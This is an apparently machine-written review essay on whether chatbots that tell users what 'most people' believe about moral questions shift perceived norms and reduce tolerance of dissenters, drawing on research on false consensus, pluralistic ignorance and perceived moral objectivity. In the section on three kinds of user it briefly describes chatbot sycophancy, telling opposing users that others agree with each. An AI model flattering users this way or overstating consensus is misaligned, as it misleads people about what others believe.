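# Chatbots as signals of moral consensus and their effect on tolerance

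## What the question is and the terms it needs

When chatbots answer moral questions, they sometimes say what other people believe. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to test cosmetics on animals, and the chatbot lists considerations on each side and adds that most people think it is wrong. That last remark is a consensus statement, a sentence in which a chatbot tells its user what most people, or most reasonable people, believe. A good survey could check this claim about public opinion, but it could not settle whether the testing is wrong, so the user still has to decide what to make of the majority view.

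Such a remark might change the user's estimate of how many people hold the view. That change might make the user less tolerant of dissenters, the people who reject the view that the chatbot presented as the majority's. In the example, a dissenter is someone who thinks the testing is acceptable. Psychologists and political scientists studied parts of this process long before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

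### From a statement to intolerance

The suspected effect has four steps. First, the chatbot makes the statement. Second, the user raises their estimate of how many people object to animal testing. Psychologists call this estimate, which may be wrong, a perceived norm. Third, the new estimate leads the user to think the testing is wrong, to hold that opinion more firmly, or to believe that the moral question has one right answer, which researchers call perceived objectivity. Fourth, the user treats dissenters worse, perhaps by avoiding a colleague who defends the testing or by wanting a university to cancel her lecture.

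The process can stop at any of these points. Chatbots may seldom make consensus statements, or users may skim past them. A user who reads the statement may already have believed it, or may doubt that a chatbot knows what most people think, and in either case their estimate of what most people think doesn't change. A user who revises that estimate may still regard popularity as no guide to right and wrong, because many past majorities defended slavery. Someone who becomes quite certain that animal testing is wrong may still think its defenders have every right to speak, and may keep socializing with them.

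Learning that an opinion is unpopular can also lead a person to treat those who hold it worse, even if the person's own view of the matter stays the same, because rudeness toward an unpopular group has fewer consequences. An experiment that finds no change in moral opinion therefore does not rule out a change in how people treat those who hold unpopular opinions.

No published experiment with a chatbot appears to measure all four steps. Researchers tend to study them separately, perhaps because the combined effect would be hard to detect. In an invented example, a consensus statement moves the perceived norm by half a standard deviation (a common unit for effect size), and each of the next two steps passes on three tenths of the change it receives. The effect on the treatment of dissenters is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations. An experiment with two groups would need nearly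 7,800 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true numbers are similar, researchers could learn very little from a null result in a few hundred users.

### Norms, and what people take them to be

In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) distinguish two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what people in a group actually do or think, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. People can misjudge either kind. For example, a student can be wrong about how much other students drink (a descriptive norm) or how much drinking they consider acceptable (an injunctive norm).

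Moral consensus statements blur this distinction. "Most people think animal testing is wrong" describes an opinion, but because that opinion is disapproval, the user also learns something about what others would approve of. "Most people buy cosmetics without checking how the maker tested them" is purely descriptive and suggests more acceptance of animal testing. Both statements could be true, and a chatbot could report either.

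Disapproving of a practice is also different from disapproving of the people who defend it. Almost everyone in a society might condemn animal testing yet agree that its defenders deserve a polite hearing. The chatbot in the example reported only the condemnation, so a user who concludes that most people would also look down on a defender is inferring something the chatbot didn't say.

### Projecting from oneself

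Users have some idea of what others think before they ask a chatbot, and they base it partly on their own views and choices. Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave the standard demonstration in *The “False Consensus Effect”*. They asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still receive course credit. Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. Each student then estimated how many of their peers would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who had refused estimated 33%, so each group thought it was the majority. Another 104 students, who only imagined the request, gave nearly the same estimates, 61% and 30%.

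The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view, or make a choice, to estimate its support higher than people who reject it do. The effect can occur even when some people underestimate support for their own side. In another of the studies, 80 students read about a class that had to vote between individual and group term papers. The 64 who preferred individual papers guessed that 67% of their peers would agree with them, below the true figure of 80% in the sample. The 16 who preferred group papers guessed that they were in the majority, at 54%, when the true figure was 20%. If estimates about animal testing follow the same pattern, an accurate consensus statement might surprise dissenting users most, and they also have the most reason to distrust it.

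Moral questions may be especially open to this kind of projection. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger effects on items that leave more room for interpretation. One person hears "animal testing" and pictures a skin patch, another pictures a blinded rabbit, and each assumes others are judging the same thing. "Wrong" can also mean anything from mildly regrettable to deserving a prison sentence.

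Ross and colleagues also found evidence that bears more directly on how people treat dissenters. In the real sandwich-board study, each student rated two supposed earlier participants, one who had worn the sign and one who had refused, on eight personality traits. The researchers scored how far the ratings strayed from "average" in either direction. Among students who had refused, the score was 140 for the wearer and 107 for the fellow refuser. Among students who had agreed, it was 120 for the wearer and 125 for the refuser. The refusers, at least, drew much stronger inferences about the person who had chosen differently from them. This falls well short of intolerance, because the score counts flattering and unflattering inferences alike. The researchers also did not manipulate what the students believed about their peers, so the study cannot show that thinking a choice is rare causes people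 to see it as revealing.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the false consensus effect need not be a mistake. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains his argument that your own choice is a sample of one from the population, and even a sample of one carries information. Someone who draws a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents should expect more blue chips in it than someone who has drawn nothing.

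Let *p* be the share of students who would wear the sign, and suppose a student with no idea what *p* is treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The student then updates on one case, their own. If they would wear the sign, Bayes's rule weights each value of *p* by the probability that it would produce a wearer, which is *p* itself. The updated density is 2*p*, and its mean is the integral of 2*p*² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. A student who would refuse arrives at 1/3 by the same reasoning. The average estimates in the sandwich-board study were close to these values, at 62% and 33%.

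But Stanford students already knew something about other Stanford students, and the more a person knows from other sources, the less weight their own case deserves. Krueger and Clement tested whether people rely on their own answers more than is justified by Dawes's argument. They had 122 Brown University undergraduates agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory and estimate how many people in general would agree with each. Measured against the real percentages, the students' errors leaned modestly toward their own answers (an average correlation of 0.16). Warning students about the bias did not reduce it, and neither did showing them the true percentage after each estimate. In a later experiment, some bias remained even when students saw that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer.

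That last result matters for the step from statement to perceived norm. When estimating what others think, a user who reasoned as Dawes describes would give a credible report about thousands of people far more weight than their own opinion. Real users will probably adjust their estimates less than that, but nothing in these experiments implies that they won't adjust them at all.

### When a whole group misjudges itself

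Projection makes people on opposite sides err in opposite directions. Sometimes, though, many members of a group misjudge what the others privately think, and nearly all of them err in the same direction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, Miller (2023) defines it statistically as a gap between what a group's members think on average and what they believe the group thinks, and defines false consensus as a positive correlation between people's own positions and their estimates of others' positions.

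The two can occur together. For example, half of a group might rate their comfort with some practice at 3 out of 10 and the other half at 7, making the true average 5. If the first half guess that the average is 6 and the second half guess 8, everyone has guessed too high, but the people who are more comfortable with the practice have also guessed higher than the rest.

The best-known case of pluralistic ignorance is student drinking. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller surveyed Princeton undergraduates for a 1993 paper, *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the surveys to see whether AI models could stand in for the students, summarizes the design. In one survey, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. Another survey,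 of 242 students, added a question about friends and varied the order of the questions. In both, students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. Since the average student cannot be more comfortable than the average of all students, many of them had to be wrong. Schroeder and Prentice add that students overestimated how uniform their peers' support was.

Schroeder and Prentice also describe an earlier survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz that shows the gap. Almost two thirds of the students chose, as their own attitude, the moderate statement that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements, yet over 60% picked one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

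Prentice and Miller also have some evidence on whether a perceived norm changes a person's own view, the third step of the chain. Over time, male students' private attitudes shifted toward the position they wrongly attributed to the average student. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, an online reference article, notes that women's attitudes did not shift this way. In a separate study, students of both sexes who believed they were out of step with their peers showed signs of alienation from the university. The pattern is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign the students their beliefs about the norm, and drinking at parties is much more social than holding an opinion about cosmetics.

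Because of errors like these, a consensus statement can correct a perceived norm as well as distort it. In eight studies with 6,464 participants, Fiore Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) found that Americans greatly underestimate their peers' support for institutions that would represent future generations (*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*). A chatbot that gave the true figure would tell most users something new.

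Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can also favor tolerance. Miller recounts a survey by Daniel Katz, published in 1931, of white fraternity members who consistently voted to keep racial minorities out. Most told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting them, but wrongly believed that most other members did. An accurate report of what most members thought might well have led the fraternities to admit them. The parallel with tolerance of dissent is loose, because the members were excluding people for their race rather than their opinions.

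### What counts as tolerance

To tolerate something, a person has to object to it. Someone who has no objection to animal testing agrees with its defenders rather than tolerating them. Researchers measuring tolerance therefore have to establish that a respondent dislikes a view before asking what the respondent would allow.

Political tolerance is the willingness to grant rights, such as free speech, to people whose views one rejects. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer set the pattern for measuring it in *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties* (1955), which reported a national survey of Americans. He described a type of person, such as someone who wants to speak publicly against churches and religion, and asked whether the respondent's community should let that person give the speech, whether a college should let them teach, and whether the public library should remove a book they had written.

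Stouffer chose the target groups himself, and they came mostly from the left. Respondents who liked atheists would therefore look tolerant without having to put up with anything they disliked. In 1979, John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus proposed the "least-liked group" method to fix this. Respondents first pick the group they like least, from a list or by naming one. They then agree or disagree with statements that the government should outlaw the group, that its members should be free to hold public rallies, and that they should be free to teach in public schools. Sullivan and his colleagues argued that much of the apparent growth in American tolerance since the 1950s was an illusion, because people had stopped worrying about communists and now disliked somebody else. Chatbot studies face the same problem. If a conversation makes a user dislike dissenters less, the user's answers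 to a question about a preselected group will show more tolerance, even if their willingness to put up with people they dislike has not changed.

Social tolerance is the willingness to live, work or be friends with people whose views one rejects. Measures of it derive from the social distance scale that the sociologist Emory Bogardus published in 1925. Respondents say whether they would accept a member of some group as a relative by marriage, close friend, neighbor on the same street, or colleague. In the running example, researchers could ask people whether they would share an office with someone who defends animal testing. A person may well be politically tolerant but not socially tolerant, or the reverse.

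Both forms differ from agreement, relativism and affective polarization, which studies often measure in their place. A chatbot that persuades a user to oppose animal testing has changed the user's opinion, but may not have changed how the user treats people on the other side. Relativism is the belief that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. A relativist may find dissenters unbearable, while someone who thinks morality has right answers may believe that people have a moral right to free speech. Affective polarization is the gap between warmth toward one's own political side and warmth toward the other, which researchers usually measure with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 85 and the other party 20 has a gap of 65, but can still defend the other party's right to march.

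### How many is "most"?

"Most people think it is wrong" is true whether 51% or 99% of people think so. In a random group of five people, the chance that at least one dissents is about 97% in the first case and about 5% in the second. A user who reads "most" as "nearly everyone" will expect to meet hardly any dissenters and may dismiss the ones they do meet as cranks. The phrase also does not specify whether "people" means adults in the user's country, everyone alive, or whoever wrote the text on which the company trained the model.

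The size of a majority could matter more than its existence. Schroeder and Prentice argue that norms get much of their force from seeming universal, and that even one dissenting voice sharply weakens a group's power to make people conform. Their experiment at Princeton gives this some support. During orientation, 452 first-year students attended a discussion of either how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, those who had discussed the misjudgment reported drinking significantly less than the others. Additional measures suggested that this discussion had weakened the pressure students felt from the drinking norm. If that is right, a chatbot that mentions a sizable minority gives its user a weaker norm than one that stops at "most people", even when both report the same poll.

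### Three users, three predictions

The effect of the statement should depend on what the user thought beforehand. A user who already believes that animal testing is wrong has little room to change their opinion but could become more confident in it, particularly if they had underestimated how many people agreed with them, as the term-paper majority did. The noticeable change may be that dissenters seem fewer to them, and therefore odder. The suspected slide into intolerance is most direct for this user. It is also reasonable to predict the opposite, because people who feel that their side is secure may see less need to silence anyone.

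A user who thinks the testing is acceptable and believes the chatbot will conclude that they are outnumbered. They may change their mind, keep their view and feel estranged, as some of the Princeton students did, or stop mentioning it. In 1974 the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence. People who think their opinion is in the minority fear isolation and speak up less, while people who think they are in the majority speak up more, so the apparent majority grows whatever people privately believe. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) describe how people who avoid a subject can end up misjudging what their peers think about it, and then talk about it even less. It would be strange to ask whether this user tolerates dissenters, since the dissenters are on their own side. Researchers should measure whether the user keeps quiet and whether they grow more hostile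 toward the majority.

The undecided user has no position to defend and perhaps no better information, so the statement should change their opinion the most. It is less clear that the statement would change their conduct, because someone who has just adopted an opinion for its popularity may lack the conviction that leads people to shun others.

An experiment that averages over all three groups could miss real effects, because attitudes may harden in one group and soften in another. A further complication is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter a user more than is warranted. If a chatbot tells a user who defends animal testing that many people share that view, and tells a user who opposes it that most people are opposed, both will come away thinking that others agree with them.

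## Laboratory studies of how perceived agreement affects the treatment of dissenters

A user who believes that most people object to animal testing may also conclude that the question has a right answer and that anyone who defends the testing is wrong. Psychologists have studied this inference since the late 2000s, mostly through questionnaires given to students and online volunteers, and without chatbots. The researchers usually tell participants what others think or ask them to guess, so these studies do not show whether a chatbot's remark would change the perceived norm. Some of the evidence on how the perceived norm affects a person's view of the moral question comes from experiments, but nearly all the evidence linking that view to the treatment of dissenters is correlational.

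### Asking who is mistaken

The psychologists Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, studied whether people see morality as objective by asking them about disagreements. Asking directly works badly because people understand "objective" in different ways. If one person thinks animal testing is wrong and another thinks it is acceptable, must at least one of them be mistaken? People who answer yes are treating the question like a dispute over whether Boston is north of Los Angeles, while people who think neither need be mistaken are treating it more like a dispute over which of two singers is better.

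In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated their agreement with 26 statements and labeled each one true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then picked five statements on which the student had a firm view, two of them ethical, and told the student that an earlier participant had disagreed. The student was asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. Students who labeled a statement true or false and called the other person mistaken scored 3 for objectivity. Those who labeled it an opinion and said that possibly neither person was mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2. Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, social conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. A second experiment, with 76 participants, asked whether each statement could have a correct answer instead of asking for a label.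 Ethical statements then averaged 2.60, not significantly different from the 2.70 for factual statements.

Participants' views on whether a moral question could have a correct answer varied greatly by issue. In the second experiment, 83% thought there could be a correct answer about the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a vacation, but only 22% thought so about abortion and 17% about assisted death. Only nine of the 76 participants gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements. Most people apparently don't apply a single theory of morality to everything, so information about a particular issue, such as how many people agree on it, could affect how they see it.

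Perceived objectivity also differs from strength of opinion. In the first experiment, students agreed strongly with one statement of taste (5.52 on a six-point scale), yet 88% called it an opinion. For the ethical statements, however, the two measures were correlated, at 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second.

Philosophers have raised doubts about the measure. Someone who answers that neither party need be mistaken may believe that moral truth is relative, or may assume that the two people are picturing different situations. Goodwin and Darley discarded seven of 102 answers in the first experiment for the second reason. One student had imagined terrorists firing on a crowd and thought the other person might have imagined police officers. In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (2016), the philosopher Thomas Pölzler criticizes this study and three other early ones that seemed to show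 that ordinary people lean toward believing in objective moral truths. *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* raises a more basic objection, that researchers in most studies of this kind never ask whether a moral judgment is true independently of what anyone thinks. More recent studies, including one by Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, tend to find that people treat moral issues as relative more often than as objective, according to *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025).

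These criticisms matter more for estimating how many people believe in objective morality than for studying tolerance, because the thought "whoever disagrees with me is mistaken" could affect how someone treats dissenters regardless of the theory of truth behind it. The measure would still fail, though, if people used "mistaken" merely to express dislike of the other person's view. A correlation with harsh treatment would then show only that people who dislike a view also dislike those who hold it.

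### Agreement makes a claim seem more objective

*The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (Goodwin and Darley, 2009) reports a study in which participants rated the objectivity of 12 moral beliefs and estimated what percentage of Americans would agree with each. The beliefs concerned harms such as assault and cheating, symbolic acts such as burning a flag, good deeds, and abortion and euthanasia. Across the beliefs, perceived consensus and objectivity had a correlation of 0.84, and consensus still predicted objectivity after controlling for how strongly participants themselves agreed.

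That correlation is very high, but it compares beliefs with one another, so it doesn't show that a person who revises an estimate of consensus will also revise a judgment of objectivity. Goodwin and Darley also pointed out that judgments of objectivity might influence estimates of consensus, since someone who regards the wrongness of cheating as a plain fact will expect other people to have noticed it. They called for a study that manipulated perceived consensus.

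Goodwin and Darley (2012) reported in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?* that participants rated a moral belief as more objective when the researchers led them to think that more people shared it. Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols write in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds* that experiments of this type contrast a vast majority with a bare majority. When a chatbot says that "most people" hold a view, the phrase could refer to either.

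Heiphetz and Young (2016) compared moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares with controversial ones. Earlier research that they review found that, on questions with no culturally accepted answer, younger children were more likely than older ones to say that only one person could be right, and less likely to say that it was acceptable for others to disagree. These questions included matters of opinion and facts that the children could not know, such as why a particular dog was not eating. Moss and colleagues count Heiphetz and Young's work as evidence that controversy affects whether people treat a moral issue as objective. But shared and controversial beliefs differ in more than popularity. People might judge hitting someone for fun differently from ending a pregnancy even if they knew nothing about public opinion. The experiment that changed the reported level of agreement on the same belief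 is therefore better evidence about the effect of perceived agreement.

### When the inference is reasonable

Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that it can be rational to infer whether a moral claim is objective from how many people agree with it, and they report several experiments in which people appeared to do so. If a question has a single right answer and people have some ability to find it, their opinions should tend to converge more than if the answer depends on each person's own standards. Convergence is therefore some evidence that the question has a single answer.

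Bayes's rule shows how strong that evidence might be. In an invented example, a user gives a 50% chance that the question of animal testing has one right answer. Suppose near-unanimity occurs 60% of the time when a moral question has one right answer, and 20% of the time when it does not. On learning that opinion really is nearly unanimous, the user should raise the estimate to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75, or 75%.

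A chatbot user has only heard that opinion is nearly unanimous. Suppose the chatbot asserts a consensus 80% of the time when a question has a right answer and 70% of the time when it does not. If the user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the question has a right answer, the chatbot's assertion should raise that estimate to only about 53% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7)).

A chatbot can produce those two rates without being wildly unreliable, if it reports a consensus in 90% of the cases where one exists and in 65% of the cases where none does. It then reports a consensus at a rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.8 for questions with a right answer, and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.7 for the others. The chatbot usually recognizes a real consensus, but it reports one so often when there is none that its statement carries little information. A user who takes the statement at face value will become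 75% confident that the question has a right answer, when the evidence justifies only 53%. Audits are needed to measure how often real chatbots overstate agreement.

Even a true report of near-unanimity can mislead if people have copied their opinions from one another. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, raise this objection to Nichols's account. The inference assumes that people form their moral beliefs largely independently. But if people use consensus to decide whether a question is objective, and then adjust their moral beliefs to fit that decision, those beliefs become less independent. In the invented example, suppose copying makes near-unanimity occur 70% of the time when there is a right answer and 60% of the time when there is not. Learning of near-unanimity would then justify only about 54% confidence that there is a right answer.

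The calculation also does not show which answer is right, let alone what anyone may do to people who give a different one. A user could conclude that the question has a right answer and listen more carefully to dissenters in case they have found it. Goodwin and Darley note that philosophers have often expected objectivists to behave this way.

In their final study, Ayars and Nichols found that people who reject a single moral truth tended toward a moderate relativism, on which highly atypical positions are mistaken. Sytsma and colleagues use the seasons as an example. If 49% of people say it is summer, 49% say it is winter and 2% say it is fall, the first two groups may simply live in different hemispheres, but the third has probably made an error. A chatbot user with this attitude could treat defenders of animal testing as mistaken once they seem rare enough, without coming to think that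 morality has one right answer. A questionnaire that offers only objectivism and relativism as options could miss this change.

### How far moral opinions follow the majority

Besides making a question seem more objective, a perceived majority may change what a person thinks is right. Social Domain Theory, an influential account in psychology, treats moral judgments as independent of what other people think. Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025), in *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide*, tested this in two studies with 731 people. Participants read six stories, five about matters the theory classes as moral, and the researchers varied whether the act in a story fitted or violated the local community's views. Participants consistently shifted their judgments toward the local consensus, and judged even harmful acts more acceptable when the community supported them. An authority's endorsement made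 almost no difference.

These results show that moral judgments respond to what others think, but they are an imperfect guide to how the user in the animal-testing example would react. Each participant judged acts with and without local support, so participants could more easily guess what the researchers were looking for. There may also be good reasons to consider local opinion, since the people affected by a universally accepted practice may have consented to it, or the practice may mean something different in that community. Kimbrough and Thrasher found larger shifts when a story took place in an alien or distant setting. A user who asks about animal testing normally has their own society in mind and has lived with the issue for years, so the effect will probably be smaller.

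In six studies with 2,671 participants, reported in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) described behaviors as common or uncommon. This information about descriptive norms changed both what participants thought other people approved of and their own moral judgments. A chatbot's remark about what most shoppers do could have the same effect.

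The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral convictions, which she identifies by asking people how far a position reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. In an experiment published in 2012, she and her colleagues exposed opponents of torture to an apparent majority in favor of it, and those with stronger moral convictions conformed less. Her group also found that people with strong moral convictions about assisted suicide were less willing to defer to the US Supreme Court on the issue. In earlier work, people preferred to keep more distance from those who disagreed with them when the disagreement was about a moral conviction.

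These findings suggest that the people most inclined to avoid dissenters are among the hardest to persuade with a majority on the other side. A user who defends animal testing out of conviction may therefore have some protection against a chatbot's statement that most people condemn it. This resistance does not protect the tolerance of a user who already condemns the testing, because they have no reason to resist a consensus they welcome.

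### From objectivity to the treatment of dissenters

Goodwin and Darley's 2009 review describes a study in which participants considered someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue. Those who regarded the issue as more objective were less comfortable with the idea of having the dissenter as a roommate, more likely to say that the dissenter was "not a moral person" and less willing to consider changing their own minds. All three results held when the researchers controlled for how strongly participants agreed with the belief, and a follow-up study with slightly different measures produced the same pattern.

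Participants' explanations of the disagreements differed in a similar way. Objectivists tended to conclude that the dissenter lacked morals, while subjectivists tried to work out what the dissenter's morals were. When a dissenter thought it acceptable to commit robbery to pay for a vacation, one participant wrote, "The other person obviously has no values." Another, who saw the issue as more subjective, suggested that the dissenter might be a hedonist with different moral priorities.

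In their 2012 paper, too, Goodwin and Darley report an association between perceived objectivity and harsher judgments of dissenters. They manipulated perceived consensus and observed its effect on perceived objectivity, but they did not test whether changing perceived objectivity alters how people treat dissenters. The two results together therefore do not show that telling people about a consensus makes them intolerant.

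The correlation has several other possible explanations. For example, even if they thought morality was a matter of opinion, most people would rather not share a room with someone who approves of robbery, because they might lose their belongings. Controlling for strength of agreement does not rule this out, since a person can agree completely that two acts are wrong but find one far more threatening.

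Thinking style is another candidate. Goodwin and Darley told participants that in a stack of five blocks, the second from the top was green and the fourth was not, then asked whether there was definitely a green block directly on top of one that was not green. The answer is yes, because if the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, and if it is not, the second sits on it. Many people say they cannot tell. Participants who solved the puzzle rated moral beliefs as less objective than the other participants did (a correlation of 0.36). In a follow-up with more such puzzles, the correlation was 0.59 among people asked for gut reactions and almost zero among those asked to be analytical. A habit of considering alternatives could make someone less certain that a question has one answer and, separately, more charitable toward dissenters.

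Tolerance might also affect how objective people think morality is. Moss and colleagues cite an experiment by Onurcan Yilmaz and co-workers in which increasing people's tolerance of other groups made them see morality as less objective. If the influence runs mainly in that direction, making morality seem more objective might do little to change how people treat dissenters.

Relativism and tolerance are distinct, but Moss and colleagues cite research that found a high correlation between measures of the two. Some of the link may come from the questionnaires. A well-known relativism scale by the psychologist Donelson Forsyth includes the statement that moral standards are personal rules and "are not to be applied in making judgments of others". Anyone who agrees endorses both a theory of morality and a policy of not judging people, so their relativism score partly measures tolerance.

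Comfort with a roommate is a form of social tolerance, but there is much less evidence on political tolerance. PsyPost's *Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology* describes a series of studies linking absolutist moral beliefs with support for banning politicized practices. In one experiment, people answering under time pressure agreed more with absolutist statements. But support for banning a practice is a poor measure of whether someone would silence its defenders.

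The closest causal evidence comes from *Pluralism Breeds Tolerance* (Panizza, Dimant and colleagues, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, leading participants to consider that others might have different moral standards made them condemn transgressions less severely and punish them less.

This finding makes the suspected effect of consensus statements more plausible, with two reservations. First, participants punished people who had broken a norm, whereas a dissenter may only have defended breaking it. Second, the experiments made disagreement more prominent, and making agreement more prominent, as a consensus statement does, need not have an equal and opposite effect. People who already assume that nearly everyone shares their view can become considerably more lenient when reminded of disagreement, but they learn nothing new from a report of consensus.

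People's beliefs about what treatment of dissenters is acceptable may also affect how they treat them. *Associations between inclusivity norms and tolerance* (2026), a survey of 12,041 people in 12 European countries, reports that respondents who perceived stronger norms of inclusivity were less inclined to avoid people with opposing opinions. In most of the countries, this held even among respondents who strongly disapproved of the opposing view. The survey cannot establish the direction of influence, but its results fit the distinction between disapproving of a practice and disapproving of the people who defend it.

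### What people convey by calling a question objective

Moss and colleagues explain the link between perceived agreement and perceived objectivity differently. On their view, people who say that a moral question has only one correct answer signal that they will not tolerate disagreement. When most people share an opinion, sending this signal impresses many allies and offends few opponents, so people have more reason to send it. Participants in a consensus experiment might therefore give more objectivist answers because of how those answers sound, even if they have not made the inference that Ayars and Nichols suggest, from consensus to a right answer.

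Five studies tested parts of this account. In the first two, with 210 and 200 participants, people rated strangers who had expressed either objectivism, the view that a moral disagreement can have at most one correct answer, or relativism, the view that each side can be correct by its own standards. They rated the relativists as more tolerant and more empathic, and preferred them as potential coworkers, neighbors and friends. In the third study, 440 participants also learned whether each stranger agreed with them on a specific issue. They saw relativists as more tolerant whether or not the stranger agreed with them. But when the stranger did agree, they rated the objectivist's moral character higher, which suggests that people value an uncompromising ally.

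The fourth study asked 352 people which answer they would give to make a good impression. They chose the relativist answer more often when they imagined trying to impress someone who disagreed with them than someone who agreed. When asked whether appearing tolerant or appearing committed mattered more for making a good impression, 67% chose appearing tolerant if the other person disagreed with them, compared with 21% if the other person agreed.

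People do not necessarily adjust their answers to make an impression, even when they know how. In the fifth study, 1,094 participants said whether they thought a moral question had one correct answer. The researchers told some of them that a future participant who agreed with them would evaluate their answers, told others that the evaluator would be someone who disagreed, and did not mention an evaluator to the rest. The three groups' answers did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.49 for the comparison between the agreeing and disagreeing evaluators). Moss and colleagues suggest that participants may not have cared enough about the opinion of an anonymous stranger online.

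That explanation is reasonable, but the null result still leaves the theory without direct evidence that concern for reputation changes people's answers when nobody has asked them to make a good impression. The result does not count against the effect of consensus on perceived objectivity, because the researchers told everyone that half of the participants would see a response from someone who agreed with them and half from someone who disagreed, so that nobody would infer from their own assignment how common an opinion was. If concern for reputation explains part of the consensus effect, that part might be weaker when a user talks to a chatbot with no human audience.

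The tone of a conversation could matter apart from any reported agreement. *Intuitions of Objectivity* argues that the way people enter a discussion changes how they understand the question. According to Moss and colleagues, the main finding of this line of research is that people are less objectivist after cooperative interactions than after competitive ones. An experiment that compared a chatbot's consensus statement with a more combative or friendlier reply would therefore risk mixing the effect of reported agreement with the effect of tone.

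### Simulating a population that follows the crowd

If agreement makes a question seem objective, and people who think a question is objective are more willing to adopt the majority's answer, the two tendencies could reinforce each other across a society. Sytsma and colleagues explored this with computer simulations of 1,000 agents. Each agent is for or against some claim, and is either a universalist, who thinks there is one right answer, or a relativist, who does not. At every step, ten randomly chosen agents each look at the opinions of ten others and update their estimate of how many agree, giving recent samples more weight.

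Universalists adopt the majority opinion once they estimate that at least 70% hold it, and become relativists if they estimate that both sides have less than 55% support. Relativists keep their opinion whatever the majority thinks, but if they estimate that at least 95% of agents are on one side, they become universalists and then adopt the majority opinion. An agent who estimates 80% support for the other side will therefore switch only if it is a universalist.

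When every agent began as a universalist, the population quickly reached complete agreement unless each agent's chance of initially holding the opinion was 48% or 50%, an almost even split. When every agent began as a relativist, the population reached agreement within 250,000 steps only if that chance was below 32% or above 64%. Relativists can give way to majorities well short of 95% because their samples are small. If 80% of agents hold an opinion, an agent that samples ten others has about an 11% chance of finding that all ten hold it.

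Sytsma and colleagues assume in their model that universalists follow a large majority and relativists do not, and the speed of convergence depends on this assumption. They acknowledge that whether real people behave this way is an open empirical question. The model also assumes that agents see one another's opinions without error. Because it contains no hostility, friendship or censorship, it shows how dissent could disappear but not how anyone would treat the remaining dissenters.

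Whether the loss of dissent is harmful depends on the situation. Sytsma and colleagues had pairs of agents play simple games in which their payoffs depended on their opinions. When both agents gained by choosing the same greeting, populations that favored universalism did much better, because they settled on one greeting sooner. When the agents gained by bringing different snacks, populations that favored relativism did better. In a third game, half the agents were musicians who preferred concerts and half were sculptors who preferred galleries, but all gained something from going to the same place. Universalism raised the total payoff but tended to lock in an arrangement that favored one group.

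In their last simulations, Sytsma and colleagues looked for conditions that would let a minority opinion survive. All agents began as relativists, and each had a 10% or 20% chance of holding the minority opinion. That opinion survived when agents had a lasting preference for their original opinion, returned to it whenever they became relativists, and became universalists only after seeing evidence of a very large majority. Sytsma and colleagues connect this to moral progress, since civil rights movements begin as minorities and need time to persuade everyone else.

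## Field and survey experiments that told people what others believe

Researchers have studied what changes after people learn how popular an opinion is from court rulings, broadcasts, polls and election results. These signals are the nearest precedents for a consensus statement from a chatbot, though none of them came from one. Most of the studies measured effects on the perceived norm and on people's own views. A few also measured behavior, including how people treated someone whose opinion they rejected.

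### Court rulings

In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) asked whether the US Supreme Court can change what Americans think other Americans believe. They first studied more than 1,600 people before the Court ruled in favor of same-sex marriage in June 2015, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read an invented expert forecast that a favorable ruling was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. People who expected a favorable ruling perceived more public acceptance of same-sex marriage and were also more accepting themselves, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*.

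The researchers then surveyed another 1,063 people five times around the date of the real ruling. Perceived public support rose sharply among both liberals and conservatives right after the ruling, but personal attitudes did not reliably change. A separate data set, with different people answering at different times, showed the same pattern.

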